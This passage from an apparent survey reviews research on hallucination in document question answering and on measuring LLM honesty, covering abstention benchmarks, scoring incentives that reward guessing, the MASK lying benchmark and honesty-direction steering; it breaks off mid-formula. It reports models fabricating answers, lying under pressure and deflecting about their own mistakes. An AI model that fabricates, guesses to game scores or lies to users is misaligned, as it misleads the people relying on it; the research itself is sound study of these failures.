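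The "hallucination rate" also covers more than hallucination. It is 100 minus the model's score, so an answer that a judge model rates 4 out of 5 adds 20 points to that question's rate even if nothing in it is made up. *PRISM* assigns an error to a stage by the type of question, without tracing how the model produced the answer. If a model misreads the instructions of a reasoning task, the mistake still counts as a reasoning error.

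The benchmark is more useful for checking whether a fix for one kind of error makes others worse. Wu, Wang and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The trained version had a lower error rate on mathematical reasoning (89.1%, compared with 95.0%), but higher rates of instruction errors (61.9%, compared with 35.3%) and knowledge errors (67.0%, compared with 43.2%).

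### An invented business with known answers

*PRISM* relies partly on published material that models may have seen in training. Roig, a researcher at Kamiwaza AI, used invented documents throughout. The method, called RIKER, works in three steps:

1. A program fills a database with invented people, properties, dates and amounts, and records how they are related.
2. It uses templates to turn these facts into leases, sales agents' reports and staff evaluations. A sales agent who appears in a lease can also appear in a report and an evaluation, as in a real company.
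3. It generates questions and takes the correct answers from the database.

No language model writes the documents or grades the answers, which avoids the judging errors that affected some of the conflict studies. Anyone can also generate a new set of documents if the old one leaks into training data.

About half the questions in the main test concern a single document. They may ask for the monthly rent in a lease, or for its length when the lease gives only start and end dates. About 40% require several documents, for example to add up the rent from all of one landlord's leases. The remaining 10% have no answer in the documents. They ask about people the documents don't mention, or about a missing detail such as the pet deposit in a lease without a pet clause. The right response is "Unknown" or "N/A", and Roig counts any specific answer as fabrication.

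The 2025 study tested 33 models and processed more than 21 billion tokens. Roig concludes that combining documents is consistently harder than reading one, but the results support this only for long inputs. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, Qwen3-235B scored 95.5% on questions about several documents and 85.2% on questions about one. At 128,000 tokens, all 24 models tested did worse on questions about several documents than on questions about one. With the longer input, Llama 3.1 405B's score fell from 70.5% to 26.6% on questions about several documents, but only from 79.1% to 69.9% on questions about one.

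Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, repeated the test with 35 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and processed 172 billion tokens. Each model did eight runs at each of four temperatures, settings that control how much chance affects the choice of each token. The table gives fabrication rates at the temperature and on the hardware where each model fabricated least.

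| Length of the documents | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Models under 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B) | 0 |

The median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the unanswerable questions at 32,000 tokens. These rates are optimistic because they assume the best temperature for each model, which a user won't usually know. Setting the temperature to zero, a common choice for factual work, gave the highest overall accuracy in 60% of the combinations of model, length and hardware, but a higher temperature reduced fabrication in 53% of them. A temperature of zero also made some models more likely to repeat themselves endlessly on long documents.

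The last row of the table partly reflects which models were tested. Of the five models with rates under 10% at 128,000 tokens, only Qwen3 Next 80B was also tested at 200,000. GLM 4.5 was not, so its rate at that length is unknown.

The comparison within each model is more reliable. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the lowest fabrication rate rose in 19 of the 26 models and fell in the other seven. GLM 4.6 had the largest increase in the study, from 7.0% at 32,000 tokens to 13.8% at 128,000 and 69.5% at 200,000.

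The test doesn't isolate length, though, because longer inputs also contain more documents of the same kinds, from 110 at the shortest length to 637 at the longest in the 2025 study. When a model is asked about a tenant who doesn't exist, a longer input therefore includes many more real tenants with similar details. A long novel with one lease attached might lead to fewer errors than hundreds of leases of the same total length.

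### Finding facts and inventing them

Before this larger study, Roig examined fabrication more closely in ten models, using equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. GLM-4.5 found 96.7% of the facts that were in the documents and invented answers to 2.1% of the unanswerable questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 found almost as many facts, 95.1%, but invented answers to 17.3% of the unanswerable questions. Roig takes this as evidence that finding facts and resisting fabrication are separate abilities.

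DeepSeek-V3.1 did much better in the 2026 study, which weakens this comparison. With 32,000 tokens of documents, it found 97.2% of the facts and invented answers to 6.35% of the unanswerable questions when it ran on Nvidia H200 servers. On AMD MI300X servers, it invented answers to 14.38%. Roig attributes the higher rate to a fault in how those servers ran the model, probably caused by an older software version. The 2025 study also used MI300X servers, so the same fault may have inflated the 17.3%.

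The two results are probably for documents of similar length. The 2025 paper describes the closer test as using 128,000 tokens, but it reports 2.64 billion input tokens for 96,000 questions, or about 27,500 per question, which matches the shortest set of documents.

The 2026 study has a clearer pair of models. GLM 4.5 Air found 91.5% of the facts and had a fabrication rate of 3.4%, while Llama 3.1 70B found 90.2% and had a fabrication rate of 49.5%. Because the two models found facts about equally well, the 46-point gap suggests that an inability to find what the documents contain is not the main cause of fabrication. A test with only answerable questions would have rated the models almost the same.

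Still, models that are better at finding facts usually invent fewer. Roig calls the two abilities "weakly correlated", but the paper's own results for all 35 models at 32,000 tokens give a rank correlation of about −0.8 between the share of facts found and the fabrication rate. Pairs like GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B are exceptions to this strong trend. General quality could explain much of the trend, since a weak model is likely to do badly on both kinds of question.

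The results suggest that poor comprehension is not the only cause of hallucination, though it may still cause many fabricated answers. They cover only open-weight models, so they don't show how often leading closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini would fabricate answers. Roig ran both studies and notes that nobody has replicated the findings with another method.

Detecting that information is absent may also require a kind of comprehension that the answerable questions don't test. A model can report Ines Varga's rent after finding one lease, but to establish that no Ines Vargas appears in 110 documents, it has to search all of them and distinguish the two names. The fabrication rate includes both answers that confuse the names and answers invented after the model detected the gap, so we can't tell from it which error explains Llama 3.1 70B's 49.5%.

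## What do models do when the document does not contain the answer?

Suppose a landlord asks a model how much deposit Ines Varga paid, and the records give her rent but no deposit. The model can still produce a plausible figure, and nothing about the figure shows that it is a guess. Documents can fail to settle a question in other ways, and the table gives four cases with the response most useful to the landlord in each.

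| Evidence | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The records give no deposit | Point out that the records don't give it |
| Partial | The landlord asks for the rent and the deposit, and the records give only the rent | Give the rent and point out that the deposit is missing |
| Contradictory | One copy of the lease has a deposit of £900 and another has £1,200 | Report both figures and where each appears |
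| False | A typist entered £9,000 instead of £900 | Report £9,000, with a warning if there is reason to doubt it |

The last row uses the standard for questions about what a document contains. Some studies instead count any answer taken from a false document as an error, which affects how to read their results.

### Why guessing pays

In most tests, a right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of scoring keeps models hallucinating, much as an exam with no penalty for wrong answers encourages students to guess.

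A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points and the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is $p - \lambda(1-p)$. This is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A model can only gain by guessing if a test gives zero points for both wrong answers and abstentions, but if a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses three, answering improves its expected score only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state such a threshold in their instructions.

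Training can create the same incentive. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, describe a common training method, GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose a model produces one lucky guess, three wrong answers and one "I don't know", and the lucky guess gets a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so $A_i$ is 2 for the lucky guess and −0.5 for each of the other four answers. Training therefore discourages the abstention as much as it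 discourages each wrong answer.

Supplying documents doesn't remove this incentive. The original RAG experiments also gave credit for right answers that none of the retrieved passages contained.

### How close the document comes to an answer

To study this behaviour, researchers need to know which documents contain enough information. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren, Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each question's documents were sufficient to infer the answer. The prompt doesn't include the right answer, so researchers can also use this test when they don't know the answer. One of the prompts printed in the paper swaps the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient", presumably by mistake. A model then marked each response as correct, an abstention or a hallucination.

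According to a summary by Setiawan (2026) in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, strong models often hallucinated instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient. The marking compares each response with the true answer, so an answer from memory can count as correct even if the documents don't support it. Maynez and colleagues would call such an answer a hallucination.

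An empty document should be the easiest case. In MTRAGEval, a 2026 competition for answering from documents over several turns of conversation, all 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which checked for missing passages and substituted the fixed reply "I don't have an answer." This earned perfect scores on those questions without judging what a text contained. Without this check, the team's own 7-billion-parameter model abstained on only 54% of the unanswerable questions, though it did much better than a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

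Setiawan tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. In one condition, each question came with five on-topic passages that a search had ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. When the prompt told the models to abstain if the context was insufficient, they answered at most 1% of these questions.

Models did much worse on *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025), where the passages came closer to answering the question. *FaithEval* tested 18 models from 2024 or earlier on 4,900 questions, 2,400 of them unanswerable. A language model made the unanswerable ones by rewriting passages to remove the evidence for the answer, leaving most of the rest intact. One question asks whether more Dallas commuters carpooled or used public transport in 2009, but the passage gives both figures only for 2015.

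The prompt included an instruction to answer "unknown" if the information was missing. Even so, the models' accuracy was 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points lower when the passage lacked the answer than on the original passages. Phi-3-medium fell from 75.8% to 7.4%, although its score on the original passages was close to the best in the comparison. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped, but the best model reached only 71.8%.

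The near match probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Commuting figures for the wrong year look like an answer, so a passage containing them is harder to reject than one with no commuting figures. The format may also have mattered, because Setiawan's models had to label every response "answer" or "abstain", which made abstaining an explicit option.

Long records contain many passages that nearly match a question without answering it. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on synthetic conversations based on hospital records. Of the 1,000 questions, 286 assumed something the patient's record did not support, and each of these drew on hospital stays that nearly matched the assumption. The models received either the full record, which averaged about 35,000 tokens, or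 a selection of up to 7,000 tokens. One selection method, semantic retrieval, chose from short facts that a language model had extracted from each stay. A hybrid method combined these facts with passages from the original conversations.

Average accuracy on unanswerable questions was 14.8% with the full record and 33.5% with semantic retrieval. Much of this gap comes from one model, Mistral 7B, which scored 62.2% with semantic retrieval. With the full record, it produced a valid response to only 179 of the 1,000 questions, and the study counted the rest as wrong. The table gives the averages with and without Mistral.

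| Text supplied | Unanswerable, all four | Unanswerable, without Mistral | Answerable, all four | Answerable, without Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 14.8 | 14.0 | 44.8 | 57.4 |
| Semantic retrieval | 33.5 | 23.9 | 50.2 | 47.7 |
| Hybrid retrieval | 30.9 | 25.4 | 63.1 | 61.8 |

For the other three models, semantic retrieval improved accuracy on unanswerable questions by about 10 points but reduced it on answerable questions by about the same amount. Hybrid retrieval improved accuracy on both. Even then, the three models gave an acceptable response to only a quarter of the unanswerable questions. Roig also found that most models fabricated more when inputs were longer, so a developer who pastes in everything available may be making it harder for the model to abstain.

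### When the missing fact is newer than the document

A document may lack an answer because the world has changed since someone wrote it. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses pages from a wiki about the video game *Minecraft*, as they stood on 31 March 2025. It has 700 questions that these pages can answer and 300 about features added to the wiki later. Unlike *FaithEval*, it lets models use their own memory as well as the documents, so abstention is right only if both lack the answer.

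One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, which received no passages, answered 8. Qwen3 32B answered 0, on the grounds that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game".

Thakur and colleagues call Qwen's response a premise denial and count it as an error. An old wiki can't establish that an item doesn't exist today, just as a lease file that doesn't mention a deposit can't establish that Ines Varga paid none. The clinical study accepted responses that rejected the question's premise, so the two studies' scores don't measure quite the same behaviour.

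The researchers tested 27 models in 40 configurations, since some models were run both with and without a "thinking" mode that writes out reasoning before the answer. Each configuration received no passages, five passages from a single search, or the same five passages and the option to request up to two more searches. The table gives the average percentages.

| | No search | One search | Up to three searches |
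|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: admitted the gap | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 |
| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4 | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3 | 68.5 | 69.3 |

Models tried to answer about half of the unanswerable questions without a search and 30% with one. In 38 of the 40 configurations, a single search made models more likely to admit that the answer was missing, even though the search could not find it. For example, a list of four kinds of horse armour may have helped models notice that copper was not one of them.

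Further searches made abstention less common and barely improved accuracy. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube. After more searches, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and used that to answer. Thakur and colleagues caution that the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra passages from the effect of the instructions for requesting them.

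The test also shows that guessing can raise a model's accuracy score. Without any passages, GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8% for accuracy on the unanswerable questions, although its training data predated all the pages they came from. It probably guessed from older rules of the game. If only accuracy counted, it would have outscored a model that admitted it didn't know the answers, which would have scored zero on these questions.

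Models that were better at answering questions were not consistently better at abstaining when the retrieved passages lacked the answer. With one search and thinking switched off, Qwen3.5 27B had the highest accuracy on answerable questions, 77.2%, but abstained on only 36.0% of the unanswerable ones. Gemma 4 31B answered 69.5% correctly and abstained on 83.3%. Its abstention rate may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept an unanswerable question only if Gemma 4 31B itself classified the retrieved passages as not answering it. Neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly associated with abstention. The comparison included smaller closed models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, but no company's most capable model.

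### Questions the document partly covers

Most of these tests score one answer per question, so they can't show what a model does when the document covers only part of the question. *Sufficient Context* labels such a document insufficient, but a user still wants an answer to the part that is covered. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, therefore scored the answer to each part separately.

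The study used five scenarios, each with a three-part question, such as whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score an applicant needs, and whether a 70% average is enough. Each scenario had six versions of the reference material, which covered one, two or all three parts. Some versions could lead a model to a false inference. One included the facts that migrants pay a health surcharge and that their family has the same entitlement as they do, but left out what the entitlement was. A model could easily conclude that healthcare was free for all of them.

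Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each answered the 30 cases five times. When the prompt only supplied the material, Claude made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama on 90%. When Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the material and point out any part it did not cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. Llama also began to withhold answers on 7% of the parts that the material did cover, while Claude never did.

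With the instruction, the models still made a less obvious error. They answered the parts of a question that the document covered, but overstated what was written there. Given the statement that "many job sites prohibit bots", a model answered a question about using one with an unqualified "no". Given a statement that most programmes require a score of 6.5, it answered that the required score was 6.5. These errors are harder to catch than an invented fee because a reader who checks the source will find a sentence that seems to support the answer.

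Mohammadi calls such additions the main remaining failure, but that result depends on which model judges the answers. With Claude Haiku as the judge, 2% of Claude's covered parts and 8% of Llama's contained an unsupported addition. Llama's rate was barely higher than its rates of filling gaps and withholding answers. With a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rates rose to 17% for Claude and 19% for Llama on the same parts, and additions were clearly the most common error.

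### How much depends on the judge

The choice of judge can also change which model looks better. Without the instruction, and with Claude Haiku as the judge, Haiku handled 54% of the parts correctly and Llama 44%. With Sonnet as the judge, the figures were 30% and 32%, a difference well within the margin of error. Haiku might favour its own answers, but it was also more lenient than Sonnet towards Llama, so leniency explains at least part of the change.

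Human marking did not settle the matter. Mohammadi marked 30 parts of the answers given with the instruction, without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with Haiku on 20 and with Sonnet on 22. Most disagreements were about whether a covered answer contained an addition, and on rereading, Mohammadi sided with the judge in some cases. Both people and models could easily tell whether a response answered the question, but found it harder to tell whether it slightly overstated the source.

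Automatic measures of faithfulness can penalize a model for correctly saying that it doesn't have the information. RAGAS, a widely used tool, calculates the share of a response's statements that the context supports. Mohammadi applied it to 20 responses and none got a perfect score, even though a human reader had found no unsupported claims in five of them. RAGAS counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement because the document didn't contain that sentence. This makes it a poor measure of abstention, although it can still be useful when the document contains everything the user needs.

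The MTRAGEval competition used a version of the same faithfulness measure but adjusted the scores with a separate check for abstentions. The winning system combined seven models and used GPT-4o-mini to choose the most faithful of their answers. It officially scored 0.783 out of 1. When Bondarenko and colleagues marked the answers with GPT-4o-mini, the score rose to 0.819, which is unsurprising because the same model had selected them.

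The official score was well ahead of the organizers' best baseline, at 0.639, but part of it came from the fixed reply to empty passages. On answerable questions, the combined system scored 0.785 and the best single model 0.782. Bondarenko and colleagues take this as proof that the system's advantage didn't come only from the empty passages, but a lead of 0.003 is weak support for that. They recommend that future competitions pair unanswerable questions with irrelevant passages, which would make the ranking more informative about real search systems.

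### Contradictory and false documents

Another 1,500 questions in *FaithEval* come with contradictory evidence, made by joining an original passage to an edited version that supports a different answer. In one example, the tiger in *Life of Pi* is called Richard Parker in one passage and William Shakespeare in the other. The models were instructed to answer "conflict" if they found more than one answer. The GPT-4 models did so 89.35% of the time on average, and the Phi-3 models 5.8%.

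The GPT-4 result looks much better than what Sun and colleagues found when they asked models to report both sides of a disagreement, but the tasks differ. To write "conflict", a model only has to notice that two answers exist, and the prompt told it to look for them. The landlord with two copies of a lease would need the model to report both figures.

Telling a model to look for conflicts can evidently also make it less accurate when there are no conflicts to find. When Ming and colleagues added this instruction to questions with ordinary, consistent passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

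The last 1,000 questions are multiple-choice science questions with false documents. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these questions correctly without a document. When given a false document, it chose the document's false answer 47.5% of the time, although the prompt told it to use only the document. Ming and colleagues describe this as a sharp decline, but the first figure measures knowledge of the true answer, while the second measures how often the model gave the document's false answer.

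Some of these documents may also support their answers only weakly. One document claims that wood is magnetic, and its question asks why a branch floats on water. "Wood is magnetic" counts as the right answer, though magnetism would not make a branch float. A language model checked that each document supported the false answer and no other. People reviewed the unanswerable and contradictory passages, but a program checked these documents, looking only for the words of the false answer. However, on a sample, people answering from these documents chose the expected answer 95% of the time.

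Setiawan instead counts abstention as the only right response to false evidence. In the misleading condition, a program replaced the answer in one passage with a false one and placed that passage among four that contained no answer. For example, it changed the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You" from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. Under the same instruction to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models that had answered at most 1% of questions with missing evidence now answered 41.6% on average. In 63% of those answers, they gave the false answer from the altered passage.

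The prompt told the models to answer only from the context and to abstain if it did not contain enough information. The altered passage did contain enough, so a model that answered "Anne Archer" had followed its instructions, even though that answer could mislead someone who wants to know who sang the song. The models also had little basis for detecting the alteration, because they could answer only 12% of these questions from memory. The experiment shows that telling models to abstain when evidence is missing doesn't protect against false evidence, but it doesn't show that they generally fail to abstain.

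The same prompt worked better on HotpotQA, where answering a question requires several facts. Changing one name often breaks the connection between passages, and Setiawan suggests that models may detect the break. If so, they are detecting an inconsistency within the text rather than a false statement about the world.

### What abstention costs

Any remedy for hallucination has to be judged partly by how it affects answers to questions the document can answer, because a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering. Setiawan compared five approaches. Two ask the model for a closed-book answer and abstain if it seems to conflict with the document. One of these compares the closed-book answer directly with the answer based on the document, and the other uses a separate model to check whether any passage contradicts the closed-book answer. The final column covers questions the model answered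 correctly when given supporting passages and the basic abstention prompt, so its value for that prompt is zero by definition.

| Approach | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with supporting passages | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstention | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstain if the context is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
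| Compare with the closed-book answer | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Check passages against the closed-book answer | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The basic prompt makes a reasonable trade-off. When the model was given supporting passages, the prompt led it to abstain on 378 questions it had otherwise answered, about 205 of them wrongly and 173 correctly. Under the scoring rule above, this improves the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.84 of a point. Asking the model to reason first added little.

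Comparing the document with the model's memory protects better against false passages, but it makes the model abstain when the document contradicts an old answer the model is confident in. This defeats much of the purpose of supplying a document, since users often do so because the model's memory is wrong or out of date. The check also fails when the model's memory agrees with the false passage. Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools and doesn't recommend them for use.

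Another option is selective answering, in which a system answers only if its confidence is above a threshold. This works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Setiawan measured this with the area under the risk-coverage curve, which summarizes how the error rate changes as a system answers more questions (lower is better). The area was 0.434 with the basic prompt and 0.451 and 0.452 with the two checks, so although the checks made models abstain more often, they did not make the models' stated confidence a better guide to which answers were wrong.

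Developers can also train models to abstain. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a small Qwen model trained this way. With one search, it abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the original model, but it tried to answer only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Some of the abstentions on answerable questions were justified because the search had missed the relevant passage, but this happened for only 9% of those questions and so explains a small share of the abstentions.

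A model can abstain on most unanswerable questions without refusing many answerable ones. Gemma 4 31B abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. Trust-Align and two similar models abstained more but attempted fewer answerable questions, and did not clearly improve on the balance that other models had already reached.

Tsvilodub and colleagues report better results from changing the reward. They first found that models trained for long reasoning abstained less reliably than ordinary versions from the same families. In Thakur and colleagues' test, thinking also made 8 of 13 models abstain less when they had no passages, often because they denied the premise instead. With passages, the effect varied. Thinking raised the rate of admitted gaps from 35.0% to 63.4% in Qwen3 8B but lowered it from 83.3% to 65.0% in Gemma 4 31B.

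The new reward, called SURE, favours correct answers and correct abstentions, and penalizes reasoning that continues after the model has worked out whether crucial information is missing. In models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, it improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning 44% shorter, while the models kept their ability to answer. This is promising for question answering from documents, but the evidence is indirect because many of the test questions were school mathematics problems with a number removed. The training examples also came from the same two collections as the test questions.

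On unanswerable questions, the models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning. If a model writes that a number is missing and still supplies one in its answer, better reading would not have prevented the error, because the model had already noticed the gap.

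## What does an "honesty direction" measure?

Suppose two models both answer "£900" when a landlord asks how much deposit Ines Varga paid. The first has made a sincere mistake, confusing her with another tenant who did pay £900. The second has worked out that the records give no deposit for her, but supplies a figure anyway. This is closer to lying, because the model represents one answer and states another. The landlord can't tell from the reply which has happened.

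Researchers use honesty directions to look for the difference inside the model. They interpret a direction's strength as a sign that the model is stating what it believes. To check this interpretation, they first need a way to establish from a model's behaviour that it has lied.

### Belief and pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to mislead. Their 1,500 scenarios each concern a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

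1. Give the model a prompt that rewards a false statement, such as a request for a press statement that the true figure would spoil.
2. Ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and add two related questions if the answer is yes or no.
3. Have another language model extract the answer from each response, then compare the answers with a program.

A statement the model makes under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts a consistent belief. The accuracy score separately measures whether that belief is true.

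The table gives percentages for five of the models, all from early 2025 or earlier. "Neither" covers evasive replies and cases where the model had no consistent belief.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.7 | 44.9 | 30.4 | 75.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
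| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

The benchmark's honesty score is 100 minus the percentage of lies, so evasive answers and answers given without a belief both count as honest. Llama 3.2 1B scores 86.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.4, mostly because the small Llama model seldom has a belief to contradict. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores. This relationship was weaker but still present when they excluded cases where the model had no belief.

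Some evidence supports calling these answers lies. When the researchers followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question that took it out of its assigned role, its account of whether it had lied matched the benchmark's label in 83.6% of cases. But automatic marking makes mistakes here too. It agreed with the researchers' labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150.

One of the six kinds of scenario resembles answering from a document. The system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. For example, a letting agent's assistant might learn that a flat has damp and that the agent wants it let by Friday. In these scenarios, Ren and colleagues treat the supplied facts as the model's belief and skip the neutral questions.

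That shortcut is reasonable when the prompt contains one plain fact, but it would not work for a long lease file. A model that gave the deposit from the wrong tenant's lease would count as lying, although it had only misread the file. Tests that use documents would therefore still need the neutral questions. An evaluator could give the model the same records without any pressure and ask whether they contain a deposit for Ines Varga.

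Ren and colleagues also avoided prompts containing claims of new evidence, because these might change what the model believes. The conflict tests described earlier use such prompts. A model that reads "The capital of Poland is London" and answers "London" may be reporting what it concluded from the document, so following a false document isn't in itself dishonest.

### Extracting a direction from two instructions

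The standard way to find an honesty direction comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues' *Representation Engineering* (2023). They told a chat model, "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world," and started its reply with a true statement. They then repeated this with the same statement but with "a dishonest person" in the instruction. They cut the statement off after each token in turn and collected the hidden states under both instructions, so that each pair differed only in the instruction.

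Subtracting one hidden state from the other removes much of what the two share, such as the topic and grammar of the statement. The researchers then scaled the differences to equal length, reversed the sign of every second one, and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most.

A made-up example with two-number hidden states shows why the reversal matters.

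| Statement | Honest instruction | Dishonest instruction | Difference | With every second sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 4) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| 3 | (4, 3) | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| 4 | (1, 3) | (−1, 2) | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) |

All four differences point up and to the right. PCA normally begins by subtracting the average, here (1.5, 1.5), which would remove exactly the shift they have in common. Only the disagreements between them would remain, and the main axis would be (0.71, −0.71), at right angles to the shift. After the reversal the average is zero, and the covariance matrix is

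$$C=\frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}10 & 8\\ 8 & 10\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.5 & 2\\ 2 & 2.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The main axis is $v = (0.71, 0.71)$, which accounts for 90% of the variance. PCA doesn't determine which end of the axis is honest, so the researchers use labelled examples to set the sign.

The honesty score of a hidden state is its dot product with $v$. Statement 1 scores about 3.5 under the honest instruction and 1.4 under the dishonest one, and the other pairs differ by the same amount. The score also depends on the statement's content. The dishonest version of statement 3 and the honest version of statement 4 both score 2.8, so a single score means little without something to compare it with.

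A researcher could steer the model by adding $2.1v$ to the dishonest state of statement 1. The result, (2.5, 2.5), has the same score as the honest state, (3, 2), but is a different vector.

Zou and colleagues' direction identified whether a model had been told to act as an honest or a dishonest person in over 90% of new examples. This is limited evidence about honesty, because the statements were true under both instructions and the model never had to produce a lie. The method isolates the effect of the instruction, and further tests are needed to show whether the same direction is active when a model misreports its beliefs.

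Later studies changed the method. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) used 200 pairs of prompts that told a model either to lie or to answer factually. It kept only the layers in which all 200 differences pointed the same way along the axis, a check that would catch the error in the example above. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) replaced PCA with logistic regression, which fits a boundary between two labelled groups, in this case honest and dishonest replies that the model had written itself. Using these replies brings the direction closer to actual lying, but their wording now differs too, so the direction could partly reflect how admissions and denials are phrased.

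### Directions for truth

Another approach compares statements instead of instructions. Researchers give a model true and false statements, such as "Spain are the champions" and "Argentina are the champions", and fit a direction that separates them. Li and colleagues' *Inference-Time Intervention* and Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth*, two influential papers from 2023, took this approach. Negation complicates this approach. According to Huan and colleagues' summary, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) needed one direction for truth in general and another that depends on whether a statement is affirmative or negated, which helped explain why earlier directions had failed on new kinds of statement.

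A truth direction concerns whether a claim is true, while an honesty direction concerns whether the model is being honest in making it. If a model has the match report and is playing a liar, "Argentina are the champions" should register as false and dishonest. If an older model has no report and learned in training that Argentina are the champions, the same sentence should register as true and honest. Even a perfect truth direction of this kind would follow the model's own judgement, which can be wrong.

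When a question comes with a document, it is also unclear whether a direction fitted to general knowledge tracks whether a claim is true or whether the document supports it. The second property is more useful for contextual question answering. Zou and colleagues also extracted a direction from RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, by asking the model to consider whether an answer was correct "based on the article". Choosing answers with this direction was more accurate than ordinary prompting with the same examples.

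Zou and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When they took the answer the model gave the highest probability, it was right 29.9% of the time. Taking the answer with the highest score along a truth direction raised this to 69.8%. They attribute much of the gap to dishonesty, because they think the model had the right answer internally and still gave another.

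Another possible explanation is that a language model assigns a misconception high probability because people often write it. Scoring answers by probability rewards familiar wording. The same model reached 59.2% accuracy when asked directly to rate how truthful each answer was. Much of the knowledge was therefore available by asking, so the model doesn't seem to have been concealing it.

### Steering towards honesty

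Several studies have steered models along an honesty direction and found large effects. When Huan and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to lie, pushing its hidden states towards honesty in layers 10 to 15 raised the rate of honest answers from 20% to 60%. Pushing them the opposite way lowered the rate to zero. The push towards honesty reduced the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only from 61.3% to 59.7%.

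Herbster and colleagues extracted their direction from 50 scenarios in which the model had supposedly made a mistake in an earlier session, such as overlooking a security flaw while reviewing code. A user affected by the mistake then asked about it. The system prompt had two versions, which differed only in a closing instruction that told the model either to report truthfully or to deflect.

Instead of pushing every token equally, their methods change only those on the dishonest side of the boundary. If $\rho = h \cdot v$ is a token's value along the direction, $m$ is the boundary and $s$ is a value typical of honest replies, the most effective version applies

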